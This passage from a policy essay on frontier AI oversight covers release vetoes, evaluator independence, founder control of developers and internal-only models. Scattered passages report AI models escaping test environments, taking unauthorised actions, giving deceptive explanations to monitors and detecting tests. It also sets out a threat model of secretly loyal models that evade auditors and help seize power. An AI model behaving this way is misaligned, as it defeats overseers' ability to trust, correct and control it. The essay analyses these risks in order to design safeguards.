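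*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way in August, makes the simplest demand, that a developer may not release a model that fails its review. Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model. The reviewer could be CAISI or a licensed private verifier. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could interfere with its work. Private verifiers would be more independent of the White House but could become "rubber stamps", because developers would pay them. Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, but the CAISI version would give it one, though with published rules and decisions that expire.

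In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that each developer have an independent internal team with the power to stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and agents working outside their test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. Before using the power, the team would take its concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

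The body's power to stop a release would rest on a contract until legislators passed a law. It would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed the contract, so that none had to stop alone. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish who can say no to a release. They admit that a developer could withdraw from the contract when facing an expensive stop, which is when the contract would matter most. Insurers, customers and cloud providers could make withdrawal harder by refusing to deal with unsupervised developers.

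| | Who tests | Who could stop a release | If the review is unfinished | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release | Nobody needs to |
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator | An agency or a court, after a violation | Too little time is a violation | A court |
| Hassabis | The standards body | The standards body, once its test is compulsory | Unstated | Unstated |
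| Sexton | CAISI or a private verifier | The reviewer | Unstated | Unstated |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A team inside the developer | A person outside the chief executive's control | A short stop, which the independent body can extend | Unstated, but the appeal must be fast |

### What triggers a review

Anthropic's proposal would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research. It would therefore include a laboratory that spends that much but sells nothing, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in its lowest tier.

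Any threshold based on computing power will become outdated. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers. The amount of computing power used in initial training is therefore a less reliable measure of danger than it used to be.

Hassabis would instead cover any model that scores above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks. Benchmarks measure ability more directly than computing power does, but they can be run only once a model exists. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a model trained on specialised data, such as the genetics of viruses, might be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests. Using computing power to decide who must notify the government, and test results to decide who needs a full review, would avoid some of the weaknesses of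 each measure.

A review triggered by a planned release would have missed the agents that hacked Hugging Face. Of the four proposals that include a veto, only the one from Rosenbacke and colleagues clearly covers training and runaway agents as well as releases.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes controls at an earlier stage. National regulators would license any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and any data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre at that limit would need more than three years to complete such a run, so the data-centre licence would cover many sites that could not train a frontier model by themselves. Licensing these sites would make it harder to split a large run among them, but would take up a lot of the regulator's attention.

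### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence from testing is mixed. In that case, the model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe, but can be released if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer would have to make a safety case before building or releasing a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes licensing similarly, with the developer making its case before development starts. Making the case this early is demanding because much of the evidence about a model's behaviour appears only during training. The initial case would have to be mostly about containment and security, and the developer would have to add to it later.

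There is also no agreed standard for "safe enough". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved problems how to get developers to apply comparable criteria for accepting risk. Without such criteria, two developers could submit equally good safety cases for very different levels of danger.

Anthropic's proposal in effect divides the burden of proof between the developer and the agency. The developer has to show that a qualified outsider carried out a proper evaluation. If it fails to do so, the agency can act without proving that the model is dangerous. Otherwise, the agency can act only if the developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk, and cannot rely on its own view. This rule would probably have ruled out Howard Lutnick's order against Anthropic's models, which followed a tip. It would also stop an agency from acting on classified intelligence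 that the evaluator had never seen, which seems too strict for an emergency.

### When time runs out

Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review. By day 30 the evaluator has seen no clear sign that the model would help someone make a pathogen, but in many tests the model's reasoning suggested it had detected that it was being tested. The evaluator wants another 21 days, and thinks the model is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 0.1% chance of disaster.

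Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could launch on day 31. CAISI could recommend waiting, and the public could read the partial findings, but the developer would probably go ahead because it would gain about $2bn from the release. The blueprint excuses a missed deadline if CAISI lacked staff, hardware or time, or faced "other constraints". A developer could benefit from answering CAISI's questions slowly unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited.

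Under the plan from Rosenbacke and colleagues, the team inside the company would ask a named manager for more time, then the board, then the independent body. If each had five days to answer, the team should start asking on day 15. If the manager and the board refused, the person with power to stop the launch could block it for a short period, and only the independent body could extend the block. But as outlined, that body could publish judgements but not stop anything, so it is unclear who could grant the extension. The plan also does not specify how much evidence a stop requires, which is the main question in this case.

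Waiting is worth more on average than launching immediately. Releasing the 1% model costs society $6bn and releasing the 0.1% model gains it $3bn, so an immediate launch is worth −$1.5bn on average. If the extra 21 days are enough to establish which model it is, society gets the 0.1% model three weeks late, at a cost of about $230m, and the 1% model is never released. Waiting is then worth about +$1.4bn on average.

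If the extra tests are inconclusive, refusing the release is still the better choice, because it is worth zero and releasing the model is worth −$1.5bn. Releasing becomes better only if the chance that the model is the dangerous one falls below one in three. A rule that always permits release at the deadline, or always refuses it, will therefore be wrong in some cases.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would be a clear improvement, as long as somebody has to make a decision when the extension ends and explain it in writing. Otherwise an understaffed reviewer could keep asking for more time, and the developer would be unable to plan.

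### Paying the reviewer

An extension helps only a reviewer with the staff to use it. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100m a year, several times its present budget. Khan thinks the main expenses would be experts whom the industry also wants to hire and secure computers for classified work. Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training it.

All developers could contribute to a pooled fund from which an independent administrator pays the evaluators, so that no developer can cut off an evaluator that criticises it. Anthropic suggests either this or government funding. It also proposes that the government rate evaluators, partly on how rigorously they explain their conclusions, and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. This would combine separate payment with independent selection, as the Gujarat experiment did, but would not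 include that experiment's back-checks.

The cost to developers is small. A developer that paid a fifth of a $100m fund would pay $20m a year, or 1% of what the hypothetical model earns it.

A funding pool protects evaluators from retaliation by one developer, but not by all of them together. For the independent body's own budget, Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit each contributor to 20% and secure two years of money before the body publishes its first judgement. That limit requires at least five contributors. If exactly five paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each be paying 25%, which is above the limit. Contributions from investors would help, but a compulsory levy like the one that funds the US nuclear regulator would be much safer.

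Hassabis also expects most of the standards body's money to come from the industry, because only a large budget would attract top researchers and pay for large-scale testing. He is probably right, but he does not explain how the contributions would work, so developers might be able to cut them after a harsh decision.

### Appeals and checks on the reviewer

Anthropic has the most developed proposal for appeals. In one version, the agency would have to ask a court to impose any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In another version, the agency would act first and the developer could challenge the decision through a fast judicial review. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, which would help a developer show that the agency had favoured a competitor.

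Hassabis does not mention appeals, but firms punished by FINRA, the body he chose as a template, can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees FINRA, and then to a federal court. Appeals over AI releases would have to be much faster, because a developer that wins an appeal after a year has lost most of the model's value.

All these appeal routes are for developers. A company whose release is blocked has a strong reason to appeal, but people at risk from a wrongly approved model have no equivalent right and usually no way of knowing about the mistake. A reviewer that fears being overruled can therefore avoid appeals by approving more models.

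Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to have someone record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act. They give the example of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023. Its supervisor had strong powers and had expressed concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the collapse. Their plan would also give members of the independent body fixed terms and let only their fellow members remove them. This would protect them from developers and politicians but make it harder to remove a complacent group.

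### A joint international developer

Another way to reduce a single company's control is for several countries to develop the most advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, describes such a project in detail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

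The United States and eight allies would found the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI. The project would own the models, limit what values developers could train into them, and vote on when to deploy them. Member countries would need its approval to carry out any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

Forethought's proposal would merge the roles. One organisation would commission the training, approve the release and license its potential rivals, and its voting members would share the profits. The proposal calls for extensive safety testing but names no separate evaluator. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, although it did not own shares in the reactors.

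The project does divide control among countries. A release would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block it. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders together 15%, and countries that agreed not to build rival models together 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. If companies bought all of them, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, but would still need five other founders to agree.

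The founders could also enforce their decisions physically, because each would hold part of the encrypted weights and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. None of the other proposals includes an enforcement method as hard to ignore. Unlike Microsoft with GPT-4 in India, the United States could not run this project's models without help from its partners.

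An internationally owned AI developer can still be separate from the body that approves its releases. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a company owned by investors from many countries but subject to the laws of its host country. If the company were American, the US government could block a release or halt development until the company met safety standards, but no other country would have that power. Forethought's project could get some of the benefit of this separation from an inspectorate that owned no shares and reported its findings to every founder.

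### Delay, entrenchment and open weights

A review delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months, while the US drug regulator can take years to make a decision. Amodei complains that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline and wants them approved faster.

The usual way to reduce the cost of delay is to limit the length of the review and let some people use the model in the meantime. Sexton would give early access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. If early users could obtain a quarter of the hypothetical model's benefits, a 30-day review would cost society about $250m instead of $330m. OpenAI's blueprint would also exempt minor updates from a new evaluation.

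Large developers can afford reviews more easily than their challengers, and several of these proposals come from large developers. Anthropic has faced accusations that it wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected the company's June proposals to revive them. Hassabis and Anthropic both exempt smaller developers, which helps a start-up until it builds a frontier model. Khan points out that the requirements then add to the cost of joining the leaders. Charging for reviews in proportion to revenue would remove most of that added cost.

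The content of the tests can also favour large companies. Hassabis would start with tests written in consultation with the leading developers, and have the body write its own secret tests later. These developers have the expertise, but they may define danger in ways that suit their own models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bar the companies under review from writing the rules. A fair compromise would let developers suggest tests while people with no stake in the results choose among them.

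Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. A reviewer cannot recall them after release, and if volunteers around the world maintain a model, there may be no company in which to place a supervisor. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to report serious incidents, but Khan notes that a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. The review before release may therefore be the only check on these models.

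Hassabis would apply the tests to open and closed models from every country. According to TechCentral, he does not explain how a US body could make Chinese developers take part. The US government could forbid American companies from selling or hosting a model that had not passed, but that would not stop a criminal from downloading it. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes people safer than technological barriers do. This is partly true for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but it is much less convincing for biological weapons, because weaknesses in the human immune system cannot be patched like software flaws.

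## How concentrated control weakens outside checks

Most of these proposals rely on people inside the developer to give evaluators access, pass on their warnings and carry out an order to stop. Someone who can overrule or replace all of those people can undo much of the separation. The separation also weakens if evaluators depend on the developers they check, if the riskiest models never come up for a release decision, or if insiders can make a model secretly serve them. Company filings and incidents document most of these problems, but secretly loyal models are still conjecture.

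### Who can remove the chief executive

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, chairs its board and runs the company. He also controls more than 61% of the votes, according to a 2026 shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His voting power comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. In the attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after its May meeting, Class B shares made up 16% of the shares present but about 66% of the votes.

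Other shareholders can therefore object but cannot outvote Zuckerberg. The investor coalition ICCR calculates in its *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) that a human rights proposal in 2025 got more than 46% of the votes cast by other shareholders. If Zuckerberg's share of the votes was about the same then, this was roughly 18% of all votes. The proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it.

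Elon Musk has tighter control of SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026 and now owns its Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before the company sold shares to the public, put Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds that majority, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

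Even at companies that founders control, the board normally keeps the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, although the founder may be able to block its use, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors appear to lack that power. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to another clause. It lets Class B holders elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as one Class B share exists (CII, 2026). Whoever held the last few Class B shares could choose most of the board while owning almost none of the company.

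| | Who can remove the chief executive | Who chooses most of the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Meta | The board, on paper | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk |

Formal power isn't always enough for a board to prevail, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, but a board without it has even less leverage. This matters for the September 2026 accord, which relies partly on an independent board committee at each company. SpaceX said it would be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and would use some of the exemptions this allows. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. Musk could still appoint a strong safety committee, but he could also replace its members if they blocked a model.

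The filings show what Zuckerberg and Musk could do to a safety committee, but the claim that either would overrule one to release a dangerous model is conjecture.

The proposal at Meta is for the board to move to one vote per share within seven years or another reasonable period. That would make Zuckerberg answerable to other shareholders but do less for the public. In the invented example, releasing the model with a 1% chance of disaster is worth $1.5bn to the company that owns it, so ordinary shareholders would want the release too. A trust or foundation with no financial stake deals with both problems, as long as the founder cannot abolish it. Stop authority set by law is even more secure, because it applies whoever owns the shares. An evaluator's contract gives the least protection, because whoever controls the company can decline to renew it.

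### Evaluators' access, income and careers

Developers have power over evaluators as well as over their own boards. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. Most of the people able to evaluate a frontier model work for a company that builds one. Academics who want to do similar research often need a corporate partner to supply computing power, which affects the questions they ask.

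A developer that invites evaluators without paying them avoids one conflict of interest but still sets the terms, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. It also has little reason to invite anyone who might embarrass it. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate.

There is direct evidence that the need for access affects what evaluators publish. METR and the investigators of the Hugging Face hack have both admitted to some restraint. Neither case shows that an evaluator hid a serious danger, but these are among the more independent evaluators, and they were candid enough to mention the pressure.

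The effect of future job prospects on evaluators is harder to document. An evaluator who softens a finding to stay employable has no reason to admit it, and may not even notice. This plausibly happens, because developers pay more than nonprofits or universities can. But finding something important may make an evaluator more attractive to employers, so job prospects could also encourage evaluators to look for problems and report them.

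Different remedies deal with different kinds of dependence:

| Remedy | Access | Income | Future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund or compulsory levy | No effect | Stops one developer from cutting off an evaluator | Little effect |
| A legal right to see models and records | Removes most of the developer's hold | No effect | No effect |
| A cooling-off period before joining a developer | No effect | No effect | Weakens the temptation but makes hiring harder |
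| Public research institutes with their own computers | Helps with public models only | Provides another source of money | Gives evaluators another career |

The last of these is close to Hatheway's proposal for a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, funded by governments and philanthropists. It would let far more people repeat developers' published tests, but it would not give them access to unreleased models. Hatheway acknowledges that independent researchers would need proper access as well as computers.

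Kalkar and colleagues want private verifiers to assess AI in hospitals, banks and other organisations that use it, as well as at the companies that build it. This could make verifiers less dependent on developers, since one that earned half its income from users of AI could better afford to lose a developer as a client. Some of them work for organisations that promote or carry out evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger market, but the idea seems sound. Its main limit is that users rarely have the information about a model that a thorough evaluation needs, so the verifier would still have to ask the developer for it.

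### Models that never reach a release decision

A developer can avoid release approval by using a model only in its own work. Anthropic's staff use the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, running agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In August the company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and tests, and had no plans to release it. A body with power only over releases would therefore have had no reason to examine it. Yet Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2's risks than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

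By November, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over the gap between public and internal models. Axios reported on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people, that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Another option was to offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Some of the most advanced internal models had given deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

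These accounts are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic conceded the main point when its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

Accidents in 2026 support this. Besides the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped their test environments during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and put malicious code into an open-source project.

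A check on releases still does some good, because internal use exposes fewer people to a model than a release does. Suppose a regulator blocks the sale of the hypothetical model with a 1% chance of disaster. The developer keeps it for research, where it is worth $0.5bn and the chance of disaster falls to 0.3%.

- For the developer, internal use is worth 0.5 − (0.003 × 50) = **+$0.35bn**.
- For society, it is worth 0.5 − (0.003 × 1,000) = **−$2.5bn**.

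The refusal cuts society's loss from $6bn to $2.5bn. But the developer still gains by using a model that society would be better off without, and nobody is responsible for stopping that use.

Internal use could matter more as AI speeds up research. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. That would be nine times the normal pace, compared with the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic. At that ninefold pace, a four-month delay before release could leave the public as far behind as GPT-2 users were behind ChatGPT users. This is speculative, but even a smaller acceleration would make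 the release date a worse time for a first inspection.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, suggests moving away from public release as the main checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she called for a government agency with enough expertise to follow how companies build and test models, combined with outside audits and legal liability. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and METR's team at Anthropic fit this approach better than a pre-launch test does, because both cover internal models.

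Davidson and colleagues would go further and have outside evaluators examine certain models before a developer starts using them internally. Evaluators could not examine every exploratory version, so a workable rule might require a review before a developer lets a model change important code or run for long periods without supervision. Even that review would not prevent accidents during testing, because evaluators have to run the model to test it. Someone would first have to check the barriers around the test.

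### Secret loyalties

An insider could also defeat separate testing and approval by corrupting the model itself. A model with what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users and obey the law while working for one person or a small group. This is more ambitious than planting a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in a few chosen situations, because a secretly loyal model would work out for itself how to help that person or group.

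Their argument runs as follows:

1. At present, many skilled people help to build a frontier model, so anyone who tried to plant a loyalty would need their help or risk discovery.
2. Once AI systems can do the research, a chief executive with exclusive control of them could order them to plant the loyalty without involving other people.
3. The loyal model would help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on.
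4. Outside auditors might miss it, because they have weaker AI tools than the developer or cannot see the training data.
5. Governments and armed forces would then adopt the later models, which could help their master to seize power.

Nobody has shown that this whole sequence is possible, and Davidson and colleagues do not claim that any executive has tried it. They wrote in April 2025 that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be very difficult. Researchers had by then trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. The second step now looks closer, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. But at least 200 of Anthropic's employees must see its full Risk Report, so there are still many potential witnesses.

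Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the work of building a model among separate teams. One team might write the model specification, which describes how the model should behave. Another could write general software for turning a specification into training examples, a third could use that software to produce the examples for a particular model, and a fourth could train the model. People should still control these stages separately once AI can do all the work, and several people should review all the code.

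This is separation of duties inside one company, and it works only if the teams can refuse an order. Suppose planting a loyalty needs the help of all four team leaders, and each has an independent 20% chance of agreeing. The chance that all four agree is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose the chief executive can replace any leader who refuses, and tries up to three people for each job. The chance of finding a willing person for one job is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the chance of filling all four jobs is about 5.7%, roughly 35 times higher than without the power to dismiss people. In practice, several sudden dismissals would attract attention, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and to tell the board when any of these leaders is replaced.

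Davidson and colleagues want security measures that also bind senior executives. One is to record a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store copies in several places, so that any later change to the model would be detectable. The fingerprint would not reveal whether anyone had tampered with the model during training.

To find a hidden loyalty in a model, auditors would need the training data, the code and its change history, and access to the model's internal workings. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only put questions to the model failed. A conventional pre-release test resembles the failed attempt, so it offers little protection against a well-hidden loyalty.

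Models can already detect some tests and change their behaviour, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that deeper access, to weights and training logs, does not solve this. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from criminal sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and finds that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable than their overseers. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The hidden-objective experiment suggests that access to training data still helps a lot, but the model's hidden objective was simpler than the one Davidson and colleagues fear.

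Having several developers also helps, because one company's models can check another's. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose merging frontier development into a single project unless other dangers require it. If one project were far ahead, there might be no outsider able to audit it, and the government would depend on a single supplier. They accept that a merger could reduce racing between developers and improve security against foreign spies, so the choice depends on which danger is greater.

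In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups*, a reader raises a more cynical objection to all these safeguards, suggesting that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies as overseers. The commenter does not endorse this view, but the weakness is real. Requiring rival political parties or more than one branch of government to approve such appointments would reduce the risk.

### The case for a single owner

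Defenders of concentrated control can point out that one accountable owner can act faster and more firmly than several bodies sharing responsibility. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public before any regulator told it to. The model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the software to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer.

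A founder with a majority of the votes may be even better placed to do this. If the hypothetical model earns its developer $2bn a year, a month's pause costs about $170m, plus the revenue from any customers who leave for good. Investors could press an ordinary board to end the pause, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg or Musk. According to Boardroom Alpha, Meta's management argues more generally that founder control lets the company focus on the long term, and that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight.

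The advantage is real, but it depends on the owner's judgement. Within a few days in August 2026, OpenAI announced it was slowing down and Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders could not tell and had no say in either decision. An owner's judgement can also get worse. Governance specialists at Harvard Law School, quoted in the Axios article on Musk's control of SpaceX, noted that exceptional business leaders often do not stay exceptional.

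Firmness is most useful for stopping a model, so the rules for stopping and for going ahead could differ. The founder, the board's safety committee and an outside body could each have the power to halt a model alone, while restarting it would need the agreement of at least two of them. A model could then be stopped as quickly as under a single owner, but the owner could not release one alone. This would also cause more unnecessary stops. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of wrongly halting a safe model, the chance that at least one did would be 27%. Limiting stops to a few days unless a second body confirmed them would reduce the disruption.

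An owner with complete control of a company still cannot control its competitors. By September 2026, executives and researchers at the leading developers increasingly thought they could not safely slow down alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. A founder who would accept a pause only if rivals paused too needs an outside body with authority over all the companies.
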